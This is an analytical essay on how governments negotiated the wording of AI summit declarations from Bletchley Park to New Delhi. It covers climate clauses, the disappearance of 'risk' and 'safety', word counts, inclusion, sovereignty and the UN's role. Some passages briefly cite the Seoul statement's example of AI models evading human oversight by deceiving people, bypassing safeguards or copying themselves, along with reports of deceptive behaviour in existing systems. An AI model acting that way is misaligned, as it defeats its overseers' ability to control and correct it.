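Supporters of a clause argue from shared climate goals that governments that have promised to cut emissions should address AI's fast-growing electricity demand in any agreement about the technology. Somya Joshi, research director at the Stockholm Environment Institute, warned after the Nairobi meeting that AI's demand for power could reinforce dependency on fossil fuels. The weakness of this argument is that not all governments still share those goals. The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate, and its delegates do not accept the argument's premise.

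A subtler reply accepts the premise but points to ways AI might help the climate. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green find a version of this reply in US vice-president JD Vance's Paris speech, which they read as suggesting that AI could help people create and store new forms of energy if it gets enough power in the meantime. They call the choice between that strategy and restraint "an open and difficult ethical question". The two are compatible, however, since a government can build power stations for AI and still agree to publish how much electricity AI uses.

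The argument from missing data is the hardest for opponents to answer. The IEA already collects data on electricity, but minerals, water and discarded hardware are outside its usual work. After the Assembly removed the word "lifecycle", Faith Munyalo, Kenya's contact point on AI, said, "We cannot talk about sustainable AI without addressing the full lifecycle." The objection that a text is too prescriptive has some force against a sentence on water efficiency, because the best cooling method changes with the technology and the place, but it is much weaker against a request for figures, which prescribes no method.

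Supporters also argue that some places suffer the environmental harm while others get the benefits. Munyalo spoke of "how much renewable energy is being redirected from developing countries" to power AI in richer regions. An opponent can answer that land, water and grid connections are matters for national and local authorities, which can refuse a permit without an international declaration. This argument works for a wealthy country with strong regulators, but less well for a poor one that competes with its neighbours for investment, or for mining, where the damage is in one country and the data centre in another.

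Munyalo also complained that most data centres are in developed countries and that Africa lacks the expertise and finance to develop its own AI data systems. A country in Kenya's position wants more data centres at home as well as protection from their environmental effects, so a clause that made them harder to build could hurt it. The finance paragraph was an attempt to serve both aims, which helps explain why the delegates nearly failed to reach agreement over it.

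Opponents of these clauses mainly fear that harmless wording will later be used to justify limits on construction. Tasioulas and colleagues see this fear behind Vance's insistence on energy infrastructure. They infer that the Paris emphasis on sustainable AI might conflict with the scale of investment he thought necessary. Declarations do reuse wording from earlier texts, as Kenya's borrowed title shows. Yet the Paris text gives little support to anyone who wants to restrict building. It refers to sharing knowledge "to foster investments for sustainable AI systems", including infrastructure, and affirms each country's ownership of its transition. In the Nairobi negotiations, Kenya tried to get firmer wording than the Paris text and other governments stopped it, which also suggests that such phrases do not easily become obligations.

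Vance also treated power supply as a strategic advantage. According to Tasioulas and colleagues, he said that the United States sets the "gold standard" in AI and that his government meant to keep the lead. A country with three quarters of the computing power of the largest machines has the most to lose from a rule on electricity, and it could reasonably avoid even a weak precedent if it thought rivals would ignore the rule. But China, its main rival, signed in Paris. The statement contained no duties, so it put very little burden on American companies, and none that Chinese companies escaped.

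Another objection is that AI summits should deal with AI and leave emissions to climate negotiators. Governments already have a climate treaty, an environment programme and an energy agency, and each new forum takes time and money. Business representatives in Nairobi complained in general terms that "the same issues are discussed by the same people, just in new locations". The Paris statement itself includes a call for governance efforts that avoid duplication.

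The argument is fair from a government that takes part in those negotiations, but less convincing from the United States, which has left the climate treaty and, as SDG News notes, declined to attend the 2025 UN climate summit in Brazil. The American delegation also rejected the climate texts in the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA), which exists to discuss such matters, and asked other countries to "bring UNEA back to basics".

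### The Global Environment Outlook and resistance to climate wording

A dispute over UNEP's scientific assessment, the *Global Environment Outlook*, is better evidence of what the United States objects to, although it did not concern AI declarations. Every previous edition since the first in 1997 came with a summary for policymakers, which governments negotiate line by line and approve by consensus. The seventh edition, a 1,210-page report released in December 2025, has no approved summary.

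Governments had met for five days in late October to agree on one. AFP, which saw the minutes, reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. The Americans had not travelled to Nairobi. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment, told the BBC that they joined by teleconference "at the very end" and said they could not agree with most of the report. Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED* quotes his list of the subjects they rejected: climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies.

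SDG News, relying on participants, reports that the United States played the decisive role. AFP's account of the minutes makes this less certain, because Saudi Arabia opposed the same references and other countries objected to other passages. The summary required consensus, so any one of these countries, including the United States, could have blocked it, and it might have failed even without the American objection.

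The scientists published their full report unchanged, since only the summary needed the governments' approval. In December the dispute resumed over whether the Assembly's decisions should refer to the report. Delegates removed the reference, though the ministers' declaration still welcomed the report's launch. The EU called the loss of the summary a "stark reminder of the pressures facing global science today", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

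Resistance to climate wording at the same Assembly extended beyond AI and beyond the United States. Other resolutions lost such wording while the Americans were not negotiating. A text on coral reefs lost most of its references to climate change after what the Council of the EU describes as strong resistance from several countries. The resolution on wildfires does not mention that climate change makes them more frequent and intense.

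A UN General Assembly vote in May 2026 shows which states are most willing to resist in public. The resolution supported an International Court of Justice ruling that states have a duty to protect the environment from greenhouse gas emissions. The United Nations' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* records that the resolution passed by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it. The vote is only limited evidence about disputes over wording, because some governments may have feared compensation claims more than the word "climate".

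None of those eight countries is on the Paris list of signatories. Five of them (Iran, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States) signed the New Delhi declaration, which recognises AI's demands on energy and natural resources, so they were evidently able to accept a sentence about what AI consumes. But the New Delhi text drops both the Paris text's vocabulary of sustainability and its observatory. It is unclear from the signatures alone which omission mattered, or whether either did, because the rest of the declaration had also changed.

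## Clauses that name safety risks

The 2026 New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", which appear throughout the text of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023. In that earlier text, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. Nearly all of the same governments endorsed the New Delhi text, which names no dangers. Much of the change had already happened in Paris, where the signatories used the word "risks" only once and critics accused them of negligence.

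### Why governments argue over lists of risks

A government that has said in writing that AI could cause a catastrophe will soon be asked what it is doing about it. The Bletchley signatories described the risks and, in the same document, set out an agenda of "risk-based policies", safety testing and public research. Six months later in Seoul, ministers moved from describing severe risks to planning thresholds for them. An official who wants to avoid new tests or rules therefore has a reason to object to a description of the risks, even if it is accurate.

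A list of risks also ranks them. The Bletchley signatories called privacy, fairness and bias "critically important", but they were "especially concerned" about what frontier models might do in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration mentions jobs only as one of the areas where people already use AI, and does not name unemployment as a risk. Adding more risks makes a list fairer but less useful for deciding what governments should do first.

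A clause on frontier AI is also, in effect, about particular companies, because few companies build such models and most of them are American or Chinese. The Bletchley signatories said these developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The Seoul leaders' declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, likewise refers to the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. The ministers in Seoul also saw a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". This wording covered several of the world's most valuable companies in the United States, but it gave Rwanda, which also signed, almost nothing to do.

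### What "safety", "security", "trust" and "robustness" leave out

"Safety" is the broadest of the four words. It can cover any harm from an AI system, whether through misuse, malfunction or behavior its developers never intended. This breadth causes trouble because some people use "AI safety" for everything from biased hiring software to human extinction, while others use it only for catastrophes. The narrower sense leaves out rights, jobs and the power of large companies.

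"Security" usually implies an adversary, such as a thief who steals a model or a criminal who uses one to attack a hospital's computers. The word tends to leave out harm that involves no adversary, such as bad advice from a medical system or a model escaping its operators' control.

The choice between "safety" and "security" can affect what an institution does. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes the renaming as a broadening of focus to include risks with security implications.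 Kraus's reading fits the institute's own statement better, since the old name already covered misuse by criminals and terrorists.

"Trust" describes how people feel about a system, which may have little to do with how it behaves. People can trust a dangerous product, for example. "Trustworthy" is better because it means a system deserves trust, but it provides no test for whether it does. Online platforms use the phrase "trust and safety" more narrowly, for the teams that deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content.

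In engineering, a system is "robust" if it keeps working as designed when conditions change or someone attacks it. The Seoul ministers used "robustness" in this sense when they listed "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation" among the safeguards to assess. The term doesn't cover a system's purpose, and robustness makes a harmful system, such as a program for designing poisons, more dangerous.

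The New Delhi text combines three of these ideas in the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". The phrase does not directly cover a system that resists attackers, works reliably and still does serious damage, though a generous reader could take "trustworthy" to cover nearly any danger.

### From "issues of control" to "security aspects"

The Bletchley signatories said substantial risks could come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...". Only misuse requires a person who means harm. The signatories explained that the capabilities involved "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

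The 2023 Bletchley Declaration hedges its language on safety risks. Risks "may" arise, misuse is "potential", and each country can classify risks according to its "national circumstances". With those qualifiers, the United States and China could both sign a declaration that mentions catastrophic harm.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific about what would count as a severe risk and gives two examples. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, wording that lets governments avoid discussing their own weapons programmes. The other is a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

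Ministers then turned to thresholds, meaning levels at which the risk from a model would be severe unless someone took steps to reduce it. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, campaigners and academics on identifying these thresholds, "with the ambition of" developing proposals before the summit in France nine months later. The UK government's press release on the agreement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, uses the firmer verb "commit", which implies a stronger promise than ministers made.

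China, which had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024). It may have been deterred by the more specific wording, by the presence of AI safety institutes that it was not part of, or by something unrelated to the text. As a result, one of the two leading AI powers has never endorsed the Seoul thresholds.

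A paragraph near the end of the Paris statement says that benefiting from AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", but it says little about future safety work. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commend the two earlier summits for "progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note the voluntary commitments made there. In the paragraph's only sentence about the future, they say they "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mainly means risks from false and manipulated content. The phrase "Trust and Safety" suits that subject, since platforms already use it for work on content. Elsewhere, "questions of safety" come first in a long list of topics for global reflection that includes linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

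The text does not mention frontier AI, weapons, human oversight or the thresholds, although the threshold proposals were due by then. The one risk the signatories named, misinformation, was also among the most divisive in Washington. Kraus points out that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommends removing misinformation, climate change and diversity from a federal guide to AI risks.

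By 2026 governments were no longer naming even that risk. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration has a short section called "Secure and Trusted AI", and one of its phrases closely resembles a sentence agreed at Bletchley Park. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording replaces "risks" with "security aspects", without making clear what these are aspects of. It also calls the work "important" rather than "especially urgent" and omits the reference to actions.

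The response in New Delhi was correspondingly mild. Governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of shared tools that they described as voluntary and non-binding.

### Counting the words

The table shows how many times each word occurs in the official English texts. The counts include section headings, compounds such as "risk-based", and the names of summits, institutes and reports. They exclude the titles of the four texts, lists of signatories, and the words "cybersecurity", "safeguards" and "secure" (as an adjective).

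| Text | "risk" | "safe" or "safety" | "security" | "frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 18 | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 22 | 26 | 6 | 13 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety and got the same numbers for Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. Their figure for Seoul is 14 because they used the leaders' shorter declaration. CEPA also found neither "risk" nor "safety" in the New Delhi text.

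By word count, the sharpest change came in the Paris declaration, which dropped "frontier" and nearly all uses of "risk". In the wording, at least, the turn away from safety therefore came a year before New Delhi, to which some commentators date it.

Small differences in the table mean little. The Seoul statement is the longest of the four, and relative to its length it does not use "risk" noticeably more often than the Bletchley text. Some of the hits are also accidental. The only use of "security" in the Bletchley text refers to food security. Two of the six uses in the Seoul statement refer to the UN Security Council and "food and energy security", and one of the Seoul hits for "safety" comes from "social safety nets". Of the six in the Paris text, two come from the stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and one from the name of the Bletchley Park summit.

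A count also cannot measure commitment, because "we plan to collaborate" on a risk counts the same as "we will prevent" it. And it misses dangers that drafters describe in other words, such as "harm" or "misuse".

A word's complete absence is more informative, especially when drafters could easily have included it. Governments had accepted "safe, secure and trustworthy" at the UN, in Seoul and in Paris. The New Delhi wording, "secure, trustworthy and robust", kept two of those adjectives and replaced "safe" with "robust", probably deliberately. Word counts cannot show who made the change or why.

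### Who turned "safe" into "secure"?

India prepared the summit through seven working groups, one of which was called "Safe and Trusted AI". CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) shows that the group still had that name on 11 December 2025, when it held an official event at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 had the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", and the wording beneath it is the same as in the final text. If the drafters took the heading from the working group, somebody changed "Safe" to "Secure" between those dates.

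Singh and colleagues write that the working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration mentions only the Trusted AI Commons, so the word "safety" may have been dropped from this name as well.

There is no public evidence that any government asked for the change. The Council's draft is marked "revised" but has no comments from delegations, and the published accounts of the summit do not attribute the new heading to anyone.

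The United States may have objected to "safe" in New Delhi, since it had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes April 2025 guidance from the Trump administration that tells federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", so the United States could presumably have accepted the word. The United Kingdom had also renamed its institute, and might therefore have preferred "secure".

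India may also have changed the word itself to prevent an argument. Singh and colleagues say that India remained committed to discussions of AI safety "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". That suggests India did not fight for the word, but not necessarily that it wanted it left out.

Indian participants reject the idea that India abandoned the subject of frontier risks. The Carnegie Endowment introduced an interview with Balaraman Ravindran, co-chair of the working group, as a correction to that "narrative". The group's work partly supports him. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, describes the planned Commons as a repository of technical safety resources, including benchmarks and methods for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

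In July 2026, India's minister of state for external affairs used the missing word at a UN meeting in Geneva, saying that India wanted an AI future that was "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that the New Delhi summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. The declaration mentions none of these three principles, though the discussions at the summit may have reflected them.

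### Catastrophic risks and present harms

The omission in Paris caused a public argument before the summit began. When Transformer published the leaked draft, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". An unnamed expert on AI governance said the text would be "inexcusably derelict" unless governments said they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell calling the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

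These critics could point to declarations that governments had already signed. France, Germany, Japan and others had agreed in 2023 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 that they should define when a risk becomes severe. The technology had advanced since then, and the heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level systems within a few years. If governments had changed their minds about the danger, they did not explain why. Transformer adds that competing countries will each put their narrow interests first if left to themselves, so governments have to address the problem together.

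A defender of the Paris text can argue that another sentence about catastrophe would have protected nobody. The Bletchley Declaration still stood after governments signed the new text, and scientists kept writing their international report on AI safety, though Transformer complains that the summit relegated it to a side event. This is a fair reply to critics who wanted only stronger wording. It is a weaker reply to Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, who objected that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. It is also a weaker defense of the missing thresholds, since ministers had set themselves a date for these and the signatories did not mention it.

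Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, took the opposite view. Transformer reports that she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. It quotes only those words, so her full reasoning may have been more careful. Her position is partly sensible, because governments have limited attention and money, a joint declaration guides how officials spend them, and a danger nobody has observed is a weak basis for policy.

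However, "no evidence" was too strong even in February 2025. No AI system had caused a catastrophe, but Transformer could already point to mounting evidence of misalignment and deceptive behaviour in existing systems. Governments can also write a clause before they settle the question. In Seoul, ministers from France and 26 other countries acknowledged "the need to advance the science of AI safety and gather more empirical data" on certain risks while also planning thresholds. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as Brookings summarises it, discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Someone who doubts the danger gives up little by agreeing to this, because most of the obligations apply only if the evidence appears. Later in 2026, smaller groups of governments returned to explicit wording on loss of control.

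Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, welcomed the Paris declaration's shift away from safety "rhetoric" about existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion, sustainability and especially the future of work. They argue that AI that serves workers requires competition policy, strong labour protections and unions with real influence, and that "AI safety" is a poor heading for regulating all this. One strength of their case is that the people affected already exist and can describe what is happening to them. Labour inspectors, courts and competition authorities also have some practice in dealing with such harms.

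Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, attended the Paris summit as delegates. They objected to the "false urgency" of an AI arms race, which in their view concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from people's use of the technology for "surveillance, control, and job replacement". They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers deploy AI.

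Governments can name both present harms and catastrophic risks in one declaration, as they did at Bletchley Park. That declaration has a paragraph on human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy before the one on frontier models. Removing catastrophic risks from the Paris text did not lead to strong clauses on present ones. On jobs, the signatories recognised a need for shared knowledge and a network of observatories, which is much less than the decisive say that Kak and Myers West demanded. Transformer, whose main concern is catastrophic risk, made the same complaint about the draft's treatment of workers and energy.

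The New Delhi declaration dropped both subjects, with no mention of catastrophe or of human rights, privacy, fairness or bias. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. People who worry about surveillance and people who worry about rogue AI have often treated each other as rivals for space in these texts. The declarations from 2023 to 2026 suggest that both groups are opposed by governments that would rather not list harms at all.

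The rivalry has some basis, however. Leaders at a summit can give only a few subjects their full attention, and different harms need different remedies. Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent does not protect a warehouse worker whose employer monitors every movement. But some of the concerns overlap. Kak and Myers West themselves warned about "unreliable and unsafe AI tools" in military use, which almost anyone would call a safety risk.

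### The American case against "safety"

At the Paris summit, US vice-president JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and urged governments to focus on what AI could do for people. His best argument, as Tasioulas and colleagues explain it, was that calls for safety regulation often come from large companies that would benefit if the rules kept smaller rivals out. A government that copies such companies' lists of risks into a declaration may be helping them protect their market position.

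The argument is stronger against general rules for all AI than against clauses on frontier models. A test that applies only to the most capable systems first affects the companies that build them, which are mostly the big companies Vance had in mind. It could still deter a start-up from trying to catch up. Tasioulas and colleagues also doubt that the administration meant what it said about fair markets, since it seemed to be retreating from its predecessor's tougher approach to monopolies.

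Kraus reports that some Republicans also distrust the term "AI safety" because they hear it as a polite name for left-wing social policy, and he quotes Senator Ted Cruz's attack on "so-called 'safety' standards". He concedes that the term sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change, and warns that this could lead the administration to suspect every discussion of AI risk. Drafters could answer the objection by listing only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they would then lose the support of those who want present harms in the text.

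European governments, as well as Washington, contributed to the change. Kraus shows that France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before Donald Trump's re-election, partly to help European companies compete. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not use the word "safety". Kraus thinks this was foolish because governments that neglect safety risks now may have to respond to them later under great time pressure, without institutions or mutual trust.

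The American position has also moved since. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed what Hindustan Times' *Trump and AI CEOs sign AI safety pact* (2026) describes as a safety agreement. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is close to what the Bletchley signatories meant by "alignment with human intent", but the pact does not commit any other government.

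### Developing countries' fear of restricted access

For many poorer countries, the danger is that they will not get the technology. The Atlantic Council quotes S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, who called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". Brookings found that the shift in focus from safety to wider use reflected a related fear that economic and regulatory barriers would shut these countries out.

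Their argument is partly about fairness. A country that builds no frontier models did little to create the risks, yet it could lose a great deal if rich countries used those risks to justify limits on exports, open models or computing power. Safety rules would also protect the lead of companies that already have the technology.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that show how differently governments state this worry. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

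Supporters of these clauses reply that poorer countries are also exposed to the risks. A hospital with old computers and no security staff is an easier target for an AI-assisted attack than a well-defended one, and a pathogen would spread beyond the countries that build frontier models. Rules that keep dangerous systems off the market would protect people who had no part in making those systems.

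Governments have also shown less hostility to risk wording in the texts they sign than in their speeches. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the two texts that cover frontier risks most fully. Both texts contained assurances for these countries. At Bletchley Park, governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and in Seoul they accepted that safety tests should consider "cultural and linguistic diversity".

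One session at the New Delhi summit examined how developing countries could act together on safety standards instead of remaining "rule-takers", according to the Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. Countries that want this could accept a clause on severe risks if they helped set the thresholds and were guaranteed access below them. The Seoul ministers left both points open, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text addresses them.

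## Clauses on inclusion, sovereignty and global governance

At the UN, governments that want a say in AI rules usually use the word "inclusive" to ask for it. In Washington, the word has been politically awkward since January 2025 because it recalls the diversity programmes that President Trump ordered federal agencies to end. The dispute over "inclusive" is partly about what the word means, but disputes over the UN's role and national sovereignty are harder to settle because governments disagree about who should make the rules.

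### "Inclusive", "diversity" and "gender equality"

In most UN debates on AI, "inclusion" is about countries. When the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China, called for "the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, spoke instead of access to the technology itself. At a Security Council meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he called for "inclusive access" as a remedy for "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the technology and data that African communities depend on.

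European governments often use "inclusive" in another sense. In the United Nations' *64th plenary meeting* (2025), Poland, speaking for the EU, defended "inclusive and transparent" processes open to campaigners, academics and companies as well as states. Russia told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI must be both inclusive and intergovernmental, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. The EU and Russia can therefore both endorse an "inclusive" process while disagreeing about whether campaign groups may attend.

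The American objection comes from domestic policy. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion, mostly in hiring, training and contracts. A second order that day required them to recognise only two sexes. American diplomats then applied both policies to UN texts. In its *Explanation of vote*, submitted to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in late 2025, the US delegation dissociated itself from passages in at least ten resolutions that promoted "inclusivity" or the "equal", "equitable" or "full" participation of women. It argued that only merit should decide who takes part.

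One phrase it rejected was "equitable geographical and gender representation". "Geographical" here means seats for under-represented regions, so an objection based on American diversity policy also affected the developing countries' main demand.

The table compares wording in the Paris statement with what American delegates told the UN later that year.

| Paris wording, February 2025 | What it refers to | American position at the UN, 2025 |
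|---|---|---|
| "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Who takes part in talks on AI governance | Dissociates from text promoting "inclusivity" |
| "diversity of the AI ecosystem" | Probably the range of developers and models | Does not support "diversity, equity, or inclusion initiatives" |
| "gender equality" | One topic in a list for "global reflection" | Wants "women and men" instead of "ambiguous terms" |
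| "progress towards the SDGs" | The UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals | "rejects all references to SDGs" |

"Inclusive" appears in the title of the Paris statement and four times in the body, but never refers to recruitment. "Diversity" appears twice, and the second time it refers to languages. "Gender equality" and the development goals conflict with American policy much more directly. Still, an official whose government has banned "inclusion" programmes would have trouble defending signing a statement with "Inclusive" in its title, whatever the drafters meant. The American statements came after the summit, so they show how the US government interprets such words but not why it refused to sign this text.

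The United States had accepted the word "inclusion" nine months before the Paris summit, when the Biden administration signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. That declaration had inclusion as one of its three aims, along with safety and innovation. By the time of the Paris summit, the United States had a new administration, though the word's usual meaning at the UN was still the same.

The Trump administration also shares part of the aim. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, complained that a focus on speculative risks keeps developing countries from "full participation in the AI economy", and he announced programmes to finance their purchases of American technology. He also dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" in the same speech.

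In the disarmament committee, the United States often proposed replacing "achieving SDGs" with "achieving global prosperity", but the sponsors refused. The New Delhi declaration uses none of the four terms in the table. It refers instead to "a prosperous future for humanity" and to benefits for "all countries" and "all sections of society". No public evidence shows that India took this wording from the American proposals.

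Replacing the development goals with "prosperity" removes the targets that critics can use to judge a government. A promise of access to AI also leaves out half of what developing countries mean by inclusion, which is a part in deciding the rules.

### What the Paris clauses on the UN would have conceded

One of the six priorities in the Paris statement is "Reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance". The signatories did not name a coordinator. A government that distrusts the UN could satisfy this clause by working through the G7 or the OECD, both of which the statement lists among existing initiatives.

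In a later, more specific clause, the signatories renewed their support for the two UN bodies from the Global Digital Compact, "a Global Dialogue on AI governance" and an "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI". They also pledged "to align on-going governance efforts, ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication".

Signing the Paris declaration would have conceded nothing legally, but it would have committed the Trump administration politically to two UN bodies, the panel and the dialogue, that only its predecessor had accepted. A year later, an American delegate told the General Assembly that the two were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That would have been much harder for her to say if her government had signed.

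The signatories also accepted the panel and the dialogue in February 2025, before governments had agreed how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how the dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly settled these points in a resolution that August. A cautious government could reasonably have wanted to see the terms before signing, though it could also have signed and then argued for narrow ones.

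"Align" is the most far-reaching verb in the passage. If "governance efforts" includes national laws, each signatory agreed to fit its own rules to those of other countries. The preceding sentence is about international forums, so the drafters more likely meant only that these forums should not duplicate one another's work. Either way, the clause gave no UN body power to inspect a company, license a model or set a standard.

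In New Delhi, governments kept only the word "complementarity" from this clause. They agreed to act "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", without mentioning the UN or governance. China and the EU both signed, so supporters of a UN role do not insist on it in every text.

### Clauses that protect sovereignty

The Paris text refers to national and international rules in the same sentence. Open AI models were to be "in compliance with countries frameworks", while policy standards were to be "in line with international frameworks". The protection for national rules therefore covers open models but not policy standards.

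The New Delhi declaration has broader wording. It says governments will work to foster shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". A charter on access to AI resources is meant to strengthen AI ecosystems "while respecting national laws". Neither phrase adds legal protection, because shared understanding can hardly violate a country's sovereignty and the declaration already calls the charter "voluntary and non-binding". The phrases are more useful later, when an official can quote them against anyone who treats the declaration as a first step towards common rules.

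Governments with opposing views can accept "sovereignty" because they mean different things by it. For the United States, it means freedom from international bodies and quick adoption of the best available technology. In IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as opposed to trying to build the whole supply chain at home. A country could be sovereign in this sense while running its public services on American models.

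China links sovereignty to equality between states. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, listed "sovereign equality" first among several principles, under which every country may develop AI and share in decisions about it. A year later China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that each state has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services. He criticised exclusive blocs that force countries to take sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He probably had American export controls and supply-chain alliances in mind, though he names no country in the report.

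Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. That position shows the main weakness of a sovereignty clause, which is that wording that protects a poor country from rules written by rich ones can also protect a government that uses AI to watch its critics. The Paris signatories said that AI should be "human rights based", but the New Delhi declaration has no such phrase to balance its sovereignty clause.

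### American, Chinese and European positions

Kratsios set out the American position at the Security Council in September 2025, rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the tone differed from earlier American statements. In New Delhi five months later, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that governance "must be local" because people's needs differ.

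Local rules are reasonable for many uses of AI. A school system and a hospital need different rules, and so do two countries with different courts. The case for local rules is weaker for harms that cross borders, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack.

The United States is also less opposed to worldwide standards than its statements suggest. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a July 2025 executive order that aims for global adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. Kratsios has denied wanting to impose global standards, and buyers can in principle choose other suppliers. But a country that adopts a complete American system also adopts many of the technical choices built into it, without having voted on them.

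In 2026 the United States became somewhat more willing to discuss AI at the UN, but it still refused any UN role in making rules. In February its delegation objected to the UN dialogue's existence, but in July it sent a White House adviser to the first session. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Kratsios as now warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also mentions a narrow agreement on AI incidents between the United States and its main rival, China.

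*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's stance even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. Some other governments have taken positions similar to that of the United States on governance. Paraguay joined it in voting against the panel's members, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised the General Assembly that his country would not regulate AI preemptively.

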